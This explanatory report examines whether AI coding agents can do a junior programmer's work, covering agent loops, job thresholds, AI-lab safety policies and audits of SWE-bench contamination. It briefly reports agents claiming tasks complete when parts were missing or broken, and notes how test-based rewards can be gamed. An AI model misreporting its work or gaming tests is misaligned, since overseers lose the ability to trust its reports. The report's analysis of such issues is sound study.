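# Automating software engineering: how to judge when an AI system can do a junior programmer's job

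## What a junior programmer does and how a coding agent works

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. Much as in other skilled trades, experienced engineers decide how a system fits together, and beginners take small, well-defined jobs within it. Since 2021, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have written a growing share of the code. The newest products are coding agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read files, edit code, run commands and react to the results over many steps. Their makers offer them for much the same jobs that companies give to junior programmers, meaning people in roughly the first two years of a software career. Employers also say "developer" or "software engineer", and this report uses the terms interchangeably. Whether an agent can do a junior programmer's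 job matters to employers and to people entering the trade. It also matters to anyone forecasting AI, because AI companies' own products are built from software.

### One ticket from start to finish

Suppose support staff at an online office supply store keep getting complaints about invoice dates. One of them files a ticket, a written request for one piece of programming work: "Customers see the wrong date on invoices." The team lead thinks the task looks small and gives it to a junior programmer.

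The ticket leaves out most of what the junior needs, including which customers are affected and how far off the dates are. The junior searches the codebase, the company's whole collection of program files, for the part that prints invoices, then tries to reproduce the bug, which means making it happen on purpose. The junior places two test orders, and both invoices show the right date. An hour later the junior rereads the complaints and notices that they all come from California. The program records order times in UTC, the world's reference time, and prints the invoice date straight from that record. When a customer in Los Angeles orders at 6 p.m. on March 31, it is already 1 a.m. on April 1 in UTC, so the invoice shows April 1. The test invoices were right because the junior had placed the orders in the morning, when the local date and the UTC date were the same.

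That explains the bug, but not whether the invoice should show the customer's local date or the date at headquarters. The answer isn't in the code. A colleague decides that the invoice should use the local date, but that the finance department's monthly reports should stay as they are because they run on UTC.

The fix takes three lines. The junior also writes an automated test, a small program that checks whether the code behaves as intended. The test creates a Los Angeles order at 6 p.m. on March 31 and fails unless the invoice is dated March 31. The company has thousands of such tests, and a server reruns them on every change. The junior then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code for others to review. A senior engineer reads it and notices a problem. The junior has edited a date function that the finance reports also use. The tests all passed, but none covered that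 case. The junior moves the change into the invoice code, the reviewer approves, and the team merges the pull request, accepting it into the shared code. After the release, the junior monitors the error logs and the support queue for a day and asks whether the company should reissue the invoices it already sent.

The example is invented, but field research on real beginners found a similar mix. Begel and Simon, in *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, spent 85 hours watching eight recent graduates in their first six months at Microsoft. According to *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), a blog summary of Begel's talk on the research, the graduates read far more code than they wrote, and did much more reproducing, reporting and sorting of bugs than debugging. They programmed and designed well, but did badly at reproducing bugs, finding their way around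 a large old codebase without written documents, and noticing when they were stuck. Poor communication was the main source of trouble. Eight people at one company in 2008 is a small sample, though few other researchers have observed new programmers for that long.

### What employers ask for

Job advertisements from the past two years describe work fairly similar to the invoice ticket. Virtual Vocations' *Software Engineer* (2026), an early-career post from August, asks for someone to write, test and ship assigned features and bug fixes under the guidance of senior engineers, submit clean pull requests and act on feedback quickly. The job also includes on-call work (being available when a live system fails) and triage (sorting faults by urgency), both for less severe problems. Government Digital Service's *Junior Developer* (2025), a British civil service post, involves extending and maintaining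 tools that find security weaknesses in public-sector web domains, for instance by connecting new sources of data, and responding to feedback from colleagues outside the programming team. The advertisement states that its list of duties is incomplete and that priorities will change.

Some employers now expect junior programmers to use AI. For its *2027 Software Engineer Program*, JPMorganChase wants graduates who can prompt approved AI tools, check the output and "remain accountable for final solution quality and correctness". Hiring professionals in *Four Years of GenAI* (2026) still expected graduates to be able to develop code, and they saw the largest gaps in code review and debugging, the skills needed to check an AI's work. *Understanding LLM Usage Among Early-Career Software Engineers in Practice* (Alencar, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 75 early-career engineers and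 found that they used AI for coding, debugging, testing and documentation. The survey recruited only people who already used such tools, so it can't show how common AI use is. It does suggest that a junior programmer being compared with an agent may well be using AI.

Junior programmers differ from more senior ones mainly in how much other people decide for them in advance. Under *IC1 Software Engineer*, Dropbox's description of its lowest engineering grade, a junior carries out defined tasks, asks questions to clarify expectations and goes to a manager when stuck. The junior's code may have bugs in unusual cases but not in the main path of the program. By that standard, the first version of the invoice fix was respectable junior work.

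British job profiles from the Federation for Informatics Professionals (FEDIP) make the same distinction. The junior in *Junior Developer* writes simple programs under the direction of others, helps to fix faults by following agreed procedures, and is aware of security without being responsible for it. One step up, the engineer in *Developer* operates the services they build and identifies problems in them once they are live. The engineer in *Senior Developer* understands the whole system, which is the kind of knowledge used to catch the finance reports. They also plan and lead sets of related work, teach the system to others and review their designs.

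### How much of the week goes to writing code

Programmers spend less time coding than outsiders tend to assume, although the figures vary a lot with the definition of coding. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 about their previous five working days. Coding took about 11% of their time, or between four and five hours of a 40-hour week. Communication and meetings took 12%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing other people's code 5%. The survey counted only new features as coding, and listed tidying up old code and writing tests separately. Only 8% of the developers invited completed it, and a company-wide security push was under way at the time.

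A smaller study at the German software company SAP found a much higher figure. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 employees estimated that they spent 29% of a regular week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. Writing, debugging and testing add up to about 53%, which is probably a better measure of the work a coding agent could affect. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two industry surveys that put coding at 16%. It also cites an observational study in which 78 professionals spent about 58% of their working time understanding existing programs.

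None of these figures isolates juniors, who attend fewer meetings and design fewer systems than senior developers. IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that entry-level developers used to code for 34 hours a week (Axios, *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*, 2026). She said this at a conference with no measurement behind it, and it is hard to reconcile with what Begel and Simon observed unless "coding" includes reading code and finding bugs. Juniors most likely spend more time coding than the Microsoft average, but well under 34 hours a week.

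AI is also changing how developers divide their time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and in the second round 82% said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of the six development tasks in the survey for which the average answer did not indicate a time saving.

### Why companies hire juniors

A junior programmer costs less than a senior and can take the small tickets that would otherwise fill a senior's day. JPMorganChase offers its 2027 graduates $95,000 to $125,000 in New York. But new hires often need weeks or months before they make a major contribution or match their colleagues' productivity, according to *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, a study of eight large product groups at Microsoft. Until then, they also take up the time of whoever answers their questions.

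The other reason is that juniors become seniors. LaMoreaux told the same conference that a company that stops hiring beginners may have to recruit mid-level staff from competitors at a 30% premium, and those people arrive without knowing the company. In IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*, LaMoreaux says the supply of talent runs out within three to five years if companies don't invest in beginners. IBM sells AI products and has an interest in presenting them as compatible with hiring, but it planned to triple its entry-level recruitment in the United States in 2026. LaMoreaux also said that AI can do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years ago, and that IBM is rewriting them. Juniors learn partly by fixing small bugs, and *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) argues from interviews in South Korea that AI is taking over that work.

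### How a coding agent works through the same ticket

Coding tools went from completing lines to taking on whole tasks in about three years. In 2021 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, introduced Copilot, an autocomplete tool that suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many programmers also began pasting code into a chat window and copying the answer back. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin, which it billed as an AI software engineer. Devin had its own command line, editor and web browser, and a user could give it a whole task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed in 2025, and Copilot gained an agent mode. Google reported that AI generated about a quarter of its new code in the fall of 2024 and roughly three quarters in April 2026, with human engineers reviewing the result.

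*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's agent runs, and the basic design is common to coding agents. A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so an ordinary program around it, the harness, carries out the actions. For the invoice ticket, the harness first assembles a prompt, the text given to the model. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folders and network access the agent may use, any guidance the team has written down, and finally the ticket. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a search of every file for the words "invoice date". If it is a tool call, the harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The next request might open one of the files, and the one after that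 might create a test order. If a command fails, the harness adds the error message to the prompt too, so the model can use it in the next attempt. A single task can take hundreds of these rounds.

The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool call. Nothing in this basic design checks whether the message is true. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, 83% said the agents reduced their workload, but 41% often saw an agent report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. The agent also has no access to the colleague's warning about the finance reports unless somebody wrote it down where the tools can find it or the agent stops to ask.

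An agent's working memory is limited. The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the history each time. If every round adds *k* tokens (the short chunks of text, often parts of words, that a model processes), then round *n* sends about *nk* tokens, and the total over all rounds is *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. If each of 100 rounds adds 1,000 tokens, the last prompt contains 100,000 tokens, and the harness has sent about five million in total. Providers reduce the computation by reusing earlier results for the part of the prompt that has not changed. But the prompt and output together must still fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. When the history grows past a set limit, Codex compacts it by replacing it with a shorter version.

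A coding agent can lose details during a long session. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 37% of developers often restarted sessions that had grown too long or confused, and 25% lost progress when the context reset unexpectedly. A junior programmer who breaks the finance reports will probably remember it months later, but an agent starts its next ticket without that memory unless the team puts a note in the files that the harness loads at the start.

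The model learns to do this work in two broad stages of training. It first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, including a great deal of public code. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. They give the model a codebase with a known bug and let it work through the loop, often many times. Automated tests score each attempt, and training makes the sequences of actions that passed more likely. Because no human has to grade the attempts, developers can repeat this across enormous numbers of tasks. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare systems, are often scored in the same way.

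The reward is only as accurate as the tests it is based on. If the junior's single test were the only one, a program that printed "March 31" on every invoice would get the full reward, and so would the first version of the fix, which altered the finance reports.

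## Deciding what "can do the job" means

Two people can agree on everything a coding agent did last month and still disagree about whether it can do a junior programmer's job, because they set different thresholds. One may count the lines of code it wrote, while the other asks whether the team could have managed without its junior programmer. Claims about AI and programming rest on at least six such thresholds, ranging roughly from weak to strong.

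### From the share of code to the Automated Coder

The weakest standard is the share of code written by AI. A company meets it when a model writes a stated fraction of its new code, say 90%. The figure is easy to collect, which is probably why executives quote it so often, but it mostly measures typing. If the junior spent the morning working out what to change and an agent then typed the three-line invoice fix, AI's share of that change would be 100%, but the junior would have saved almost no time.

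AI's share of the code can also rise without anyone doing less work. If a team still writes 100 lines a day by hand, and its agents add 900 lines that nobody would have bothered to write before, AI's share is 90%. Anthropic gave a real example in its August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. It also said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's own researchers use agents, describes the amount of code as a figure that is easy to gather but hard to interpret.

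Parity on single tasks is a stronger threshold. A system reaches it when, given the same written tasks and files as a junior, it succeeds at least as often. This tests whether the code works, but somebody else has already chosen the task, described it and decided what counts as success. Some of that work can fall to the junior. The invoice ticket became well defined only after the junior had worked on it for a while, and the graduates whom Begel and Simon watched at Microsoft had much of their trouble before they reached the coding. Haldar, in *LLMs eat entry-level SWEs*, an essay from around the time of Google's Gemini 1.5 model, argued that this hardly matters for beginners, because more senior engineers break a design into well-defined tasks before a beginner sees any of it. If that were the whole job, parity on tasks would nearly settle the question, but Haldar also expected beginners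 to release their code and debug it afterwards, and a test of single tasks normally stops before then.

A third threshold is earning about as much as a competent freelancer would from the same jobs, which clients have posted with a fee. Researchers have turned such jobs into a benchmark. Scoring by fees gives large jobs more weight than small ones, and a client who pays presumably wanted the result. But companies tend to give freelancers the work that is easiest to hand to a stranger. A freelancer who fixes the invoice date doesn't usually watch the support queue the next day, or know that the finance department uses the same function. Total earnings also leave out the damage from failures. A system that finishes five $100 jobs and ruins the client's database on the sixth has earned as much as one that finishes five and declines the sixth.

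A drop-in replacement takes over a worker's assignments with no more supervision or reorganisation than the worker would need. To test this, a company could put the system on a team in place of a junior, with the same tickets and the same access to colleagues, and ask everyone else to carry on as usual. The system passes if, after a normal settling-in period, the work is done as well as before. This threshold covers the vague tickets and the follow-up that the weaker ones leave out. However, it doesn't take price into account, and a replacement that costs three times as much as a junior is not much use. It also excludes some systems that a company would be glad to have. For example, a team might have to spend a week writing down its unwritten rules before an agent can work there, after which the agent does the work of two people. That agent is not a drop-in replacement, because the team had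 to reorganise for it.

The indifference test leaves those trade-offs to the employer. A system passes if a company offered either the system or a new hire, each at its full cost, would have no preference. Unlike the drop-in replacement test, this one takes into account price and the chance that the junior will become a senior in a few years. That chance usually makes the indifference test harder to pass. But a very cheap agent could pass it because of its price, even if it needed twice the supervision and so wasn't a drop-in replacement.

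Indifference measures an employer's preference, and employers can be wrong about what they are getting. It also depends on what tools the new hire may use. A junior with a coding agent is harder to match than one without, and employers such as JPMorganChase now expect graduates to use AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines one milestone as the point when an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. An employer choosing between an agent and a graduate in 2026 faces a different comparison, because the graduate will use an agent too.

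The same group's Automated Coder is the most demanding of the six. It is a system that could replace all the human programming work at a leading AI company, including designing systems and reviewing juniors' work. The group uses the milestone to forecast when AI might speed up its own development, and senior work matters a great deal for that purpose. But an agent could close every ticket a junior gets and still fall well short of the milestone, so an employer learns little about juniors' work from a system's failure to reach it. Success would be much more informative, although an AI company can spend far more on computing than an online office supply store can, and its code may be better suited to agents.

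### Most of the tasks and the whole job

Much of the confusion between these thresholds comes from treating a job as a list of tasks. An agent that automates 90% of a junior's work might finish nine tickets out of ten alone, or it might do nine tenths of the work on every ticket. In the first case, a person has to deal with only one ticket in ten, provided that somebody can tell which one, so there is much less need for a person who understands each change. In the second, a person still has to read what the agent did on every ticket and complete it.

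Even then, the number of jobs need not fall in proportion to the work automated. Suppose an agent takes over 32 hours of a junior's 40-hour week. The remaining eight hours might go on asking colleagues what a ticket means, being on call and dealing with the agent's mistakes. A team with one junior still needs someone for those eight hours. A company with five juniors on five teams could in principle combine the remaining 40 hours into one full-time job, but whoever held it would have to know five codebases and attend five sets of meetings. Automating 80% of the work could therefore remove four of the five jobs or none of them, depending on how well the remaining work can be combined.

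A similar calculation limits how much faster people can work. If coding fills a fraction *p* of the week, and AI cuts that time to zero while everything else stays the same, people get through their work 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Microsoft developers reported spending 11% of their time on coding, so they would work about 1.12 times as fast. SAP employees reported spending 53% on writing, debugging and testing together, so automating all three would make them about 2.1 times as fast. A company can therefore have AI write nearly all its code and still not double its speed. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

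The formula leaves out work that automation creates, such as reviewing what the agent wrote. It also leaves out changes in what people attempt. A team that can fix small bugs faster will probably fix more of them, including some it used to ignore, so some of the time saved on each bug will go to fixing others.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI put in their safety policies

AI companies have had to make comparisons with human workers precise because their safety policies tie extra precautions to what a model can do. The clearest example was in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Its AI R&D-4 threshold covered any model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". "Fully" means that the model must be able to do the whole job, and "remote-only" excludes work that requires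 being physically in the office. This standard is close to drop-in replacement, but it describes a researcher rather than a programmer and sets no limit on cost.

If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to protect it against theft by non-state attackers and argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. The company also set an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. It considered a model that fell short of the checkpoint to be safely below the threshold. A model that reached the checkpoint needed further tests, because success on the tasks was not enough to show that it could do the job.

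On February 10, Anthropic (2026) stated on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, did not cross AI R&D-4. But it added that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. One main reason, according to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), was that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models were clearly approaching a threshold, but no test could settle whether they had passed it. The other main reason was that Anthropic no longer wanted to promise expensive safeguards that rivals might not adopt.

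The timing looks convenient, since Anthropic dropped the entry-level test just as it was struggling to tell whether a model had passed. But it had already committed to publishing a report on sabotage risks for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

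The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a much higher threshold. A model crosses it only if it could replace Anthropic's "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. So a model could do everything an entry-level researcher does without crossing it. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. Programming tasks alone may no longer provide such a threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company's best task-based tests in this area have saturated, meaning models score too close to the top to be told apart.

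OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a more experienced worker as its benchmark. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The threshold depends on how much the researchers gain, not on whether the model can do an engineer's job. An agent that ran thousands of small experiments overnight might help a researcher as much as a good engineer would, even if it couldn't do half of what the engineer does. The gain is measured against what those researchers could do in 2024, so it includes every improvement from AI since then, even those that researchers now take for granted.

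OpenAI has not changed this threshold the way Anthropic changed its own. In August 2026, it announced that it would rewrite the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The stated reasons were a security incident and the hacking abilities of its Astra model, not the comparison with an engineer. On September 1, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra*. It also grades itself on self-improvement. According to the forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, this was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's safety documentation with no outside evaluators.

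### Three predictions scored by different thresholds

Forecasts about programming often have no stated threshold, so forecasters and their critics can both claim they were right. Three of the best-known examples follow.

| Prediction | Correct, or nearly so, as a claim about | Wrong or unproven as a claim about |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | The share of code at Anthropic | The share of code across the industry, or replacing programmers |
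| Mark Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI will probably work as a mid-level engineer in 2025 | Single programming tasks | Drop-in replacement of a mid-level engineer |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 | Well-defined tasks under human direction | Drop-in replacement of a human intern |

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The deadline was September 2025. He also said that AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months, or by March 2026. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. It had not come true across the industry. Even at Google, which builds its own models and has every reason to use them, the figure was only about three quarters in April 2026, after both deadlines.

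Neither result is strong evidence about jobs. Amodei had told the same audience that programmers would still have to specify what they were trying to build and make the main design decisions. People who thought he had forecast that programmers would be gone by the autumn were judging a stronger claim than the one he made. That stronger claim would have failed, since Anthropic itself judged in February 2026 that its newest model could not fully do an entry-level researcher's work.

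Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI in 2025 that could effectively be a mid-level engineer able to write code. If he meant single tasks, the prediction holds up fairly well, because coding agents on sale by the end of that year could finish many self-contained programming tasks that would take a skilled person hours. But a mid-level engineer also runs services, notices problems in them and works with much less guidance than a junior, and no company had shown that an agent could take over all of that. Anthropic's judgement on Opus 4.6 again counts against the idea that AI could do the whole job, although it concerned research and not ordinary engineering. Because Zuckerberg said "effectively", it is hard to hold him to either reading.

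OpenAI's goal is the most useful of the three because the company later published a definition and some measurements. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Ammon News, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, originally called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. In March the plan was for an "autonomous" research intern that could handle tasks of a few days, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). On September 6 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal. Its definition no longer called the intern "autonomous" and instead described a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

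OpenAI's claim is believable by the September definition. Its researchers had increased their use of agents, which by mid-August were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. However, this figure measures effort, so an agent that spends a day without making progress adds as much to it as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI also used an AI agent to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But the analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and researchers had presumably chosen to delegate the work they thought an agent could do.

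Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This weakens any claim that the system works as an autonomous intern, especially on tasks of several days. It doesn't quite refute the comparison with a human intern, who would also need help. Judging that comparison requires knowing how often human interns need correcting on the same tasks and how long each correction takes, which OpenAI doesn't report. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI also handled every stage of the exercise itself, from choosing the goal to grading the result.

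### The threshold for a junior programmer

In this report, a system can do a junior programmer's assigned work when it produces accepted changes on ordinary tickets, at a junior's level of supervision and at no greater cost. An accepted change is a pull request that a responsible reviewer would merge. Passing the automated tests isn't enough. The first version of the invoice fix passed them, but the junior had to correct it once before the team merged it. An agent whose version needs one correction of similar size has therefore done no worse.

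Ordinary tickets are the ones the team would have given to a junior, including the vague ones. If someone removes every ticket that looks awkward for an agent, the result depends on that person's skill at choosing tickets as much as on the agent's skill at programming. The system should also deal with missing information as a junior would, by searching for it or asking. A system that asks whether an invoice should use the customer's time zone has done something useful, and the minute a colleague spends answering counts as supervision.

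Supervision needs a limit because an agent can appear to do a junior's work while moving much of it to a senior. If a senior spends one hour helping a junior with a ticket but three hours explaining the same ticket to an agent and repairing the result, the company has gained very little, even if the final code is excellent. The limit on cost prevents a company from making an agent look more capable than it is by running it a hundred times on each ticket and having a person pick the best attempt.

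This threshold is stricter than parity on single tasks because it starts from a team's real tickets and ends with a reviewer's decision. It is less strict than drop-in replacement, since a team may write down its conventions or reorganise its tickets for the agent, as long as it counts the time. It is also easier to apply than the indifference test, because a company can observe merged changes, hours and bills within a few months but can only guess which juniors will be good seniors in five years.

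Testing a system on tickets is convenient, but a system could pass and still leave part of the job undone. Tickets don't cover problems that nobody has noticed, or the help a colleague needs during an outage. An employer who wants to replace a junior altogether has to test for those separately and decide where the next seniors will come from.

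## Testing the system on single programming tasks

The easiest part of that threshold to test is whether an agent can finish a task that someone has already written down. Since 2023, researchers have mostly tested this with SWE-bench, a benchmark made from old bug reports. Model announcements routinely included scores on one version, SWE-bench Verified, until OpenAI argued in February 2026 that those scores no longer meant much.

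### How an old bug becomes a test

SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that programmers have already solved in 12 public Python projects. For each task, the agent receives the original problem report and the code as it was just before the pull request that solved the problem, and writes a change. A scoring program applies the change and runs two sets of hidden tests, both drawn from that pull request. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set passed on the old code and must still pass, which catches changes that fix one thing and break another. The agent solves a task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

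The invoice bug would be easy to turn into a benchmark task. Researchers would restore the code to the day before the fix, give the agent the ticket and run the junior's test on its solution. But the score could be too high or too low. The junior's first version would get full credit even though it damaged the finance reports. An agent that chose the date at headquarters could get no credit, although the ticket never mentioned which date to use. The junior could ask a colleague about that, but an agent working on SWE-bench can't.

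### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI knew early on that some of the original tasks were unfair. It had experienced engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers checking each task, and kept the 500 that looked sound. It released these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

Scores rose quickly. Anthropic's models went from solving about a fifth of the tasks to about four fifths in fifteen months, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of the company's published results. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model from any company to pass 80%. Progress then seemed to stall, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

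OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, done to find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults that made them extremely hard or impossible even for a very good programmer. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description didn't specify. The tests for one task, about a Python code-checking tool, imported a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentioned, so an agent that fixed the bug but gave its function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One mathematics task described a single bug, but its tests came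 from a pull request that had fixed three.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the audited tasks, which a strong model had trouble with. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, were therefore faulty, which should have kept a legitimate score below roughly 84%. But R&D World (2026) reports that Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% by June 2026. That score means it failed only 22 or 23 tasks, so even if all of those were faulty, it passed about 60 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered close to impossible.

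Contamination probably explains much of this. A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers are in a model's training data, so the model can partly recall a solution instead of working it out. SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because its bug reports and fixes are all public and come from popular projects that AI companies train on. OpenAI first noticed the problem when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the nearly impossible tasks. In one, the hidden tests required an option called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it.

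OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task, for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three sometimes reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix for a bug in how a website checked usernames when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorization had added to any model's score. Some of the 60 passes may reflect real skill, because a better model is also better at predicting what a project's programmers would have called a function.

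Newer tasks give a rough idea of how much contamination raises scores. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* reports that it solved 52.9% of bugs from January 2026, which were much less likely to be in its training data. The newer tasks may be harder, or more of them may be faulty, so contamination may not explain the whole 28-point difference.

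OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a different test, since Anthropic's models were ahead on SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI's evidence implicated its own model too, and Anthropic eventually also stopped highlighting the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, still had a section on SWE-bench Verified, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, listed other versions of SWE-bench and left that one out.

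### Harder bugs, paid jobs and whole programs

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, 18 of which are private company code. The tasks require larger changes, but the scoring is essentially the same. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review judged 200 of the 731 broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task judged 249 broken.

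Some of the faults make tasks too easy, which may help explain how a system could score 80.3% on a test where 30% of the tasks are broken. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers judged that the main fault was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Faults that make tasks too easy don't neatly cancel out those that make tasks too hard, and a buyer can't tell from a score of 80% how many passes were undeserved.

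*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines which coding benchmarks AI companies used in their reports on three leading models in October 2026. None of the three reports used SWE-bench Verified, and only Anthropic's used SWE-bench Pro. All three used DeepSWE. Its builders wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, so there is no earlier fix that a model could have memorized.

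SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, scores a model by how much money it would have earned on real freelance work. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes it as a set of more than 1,400 software jobs for which clients had paid about $1 million in total, or around $700 each. This score can differ widely from the success rate. If nine jobs pay $100 each and a tenth pays $5,000, a system that completes only the nine small ones has a success rate of 90% but earns 15% of the money. None of the three October reports included SWE-Lancer, so there are no comparable scores for the models they covered.

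Some tests from 2026 involve building whole programs from a specification. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent official documents, such as the published standard for a file format, and requires it to write a program that follows them. Each of the 22 programs needs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code, which the researchers estimate would take an experienced developer weeks or months. The agent can see about a tenth of the tests and may submit as often as it likes, but it succeeds only if the final version passes every hidden test. To limit contamination, the programs must be in MoonBit, a new language with little public code to copy. A model that has seen the same kind of program in Python may still be able to translate the design from memory.

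OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 in early 2026, including all 14 easy and medium tasks and five of the eight hard ones. It took 1.7 hours on average on the hard tasks. One of its three failures passed 4,295 of 4,312 tests, so a program that counts as a failure can be very close to working. The models in that experiment are now several releases old, and current ones would probably do better.

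This is impressive, but it is quite different from a junior's work because the specifications are unusually complete and the agent starts with an almost empty folder instead of a large old codebase. However, SWE-AGI shows that agents, like juniors, spend much of their effort reading code. On the hard tasks, reading and searching made up 41% to 65% of their recorded actions, depending on the model.

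Two newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 large projects, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, with up to 20 hours for each attempt. FrontierCode consists of changes specified by the projects' maintainers, and its graders also assess code quality. In Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission earns points on a weighted checklist but gets zero if it has any fault serious enough to block a merge. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE and 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a newer version. The previous model, released in September, had scored 56.3% and 32.4%.

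| Benchmark | What the tasks are | Number of tasks | Scoring rule | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Old bugs in public Python projects | 500 | Every hidden test passes | 95.5%, Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Larger changes to public and private code | 1,865 (731 public) | Every hidden test passes | 80.3% on the public tasks, Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 |
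| SWE-Lancer | Freelance jobs with real fees | More than 1,400 | Fees earned, out of about $1 million | None in the October 2026 reports |
| SWE-AGI | Whole programs from official standards | 22 | Every hidden test passes | 86.4%, GPT-5.3-Codex, early 2026 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Large engineering and research projects | 34 | 0 to 100% per task, averaged over five runs | 69.9%, Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 |
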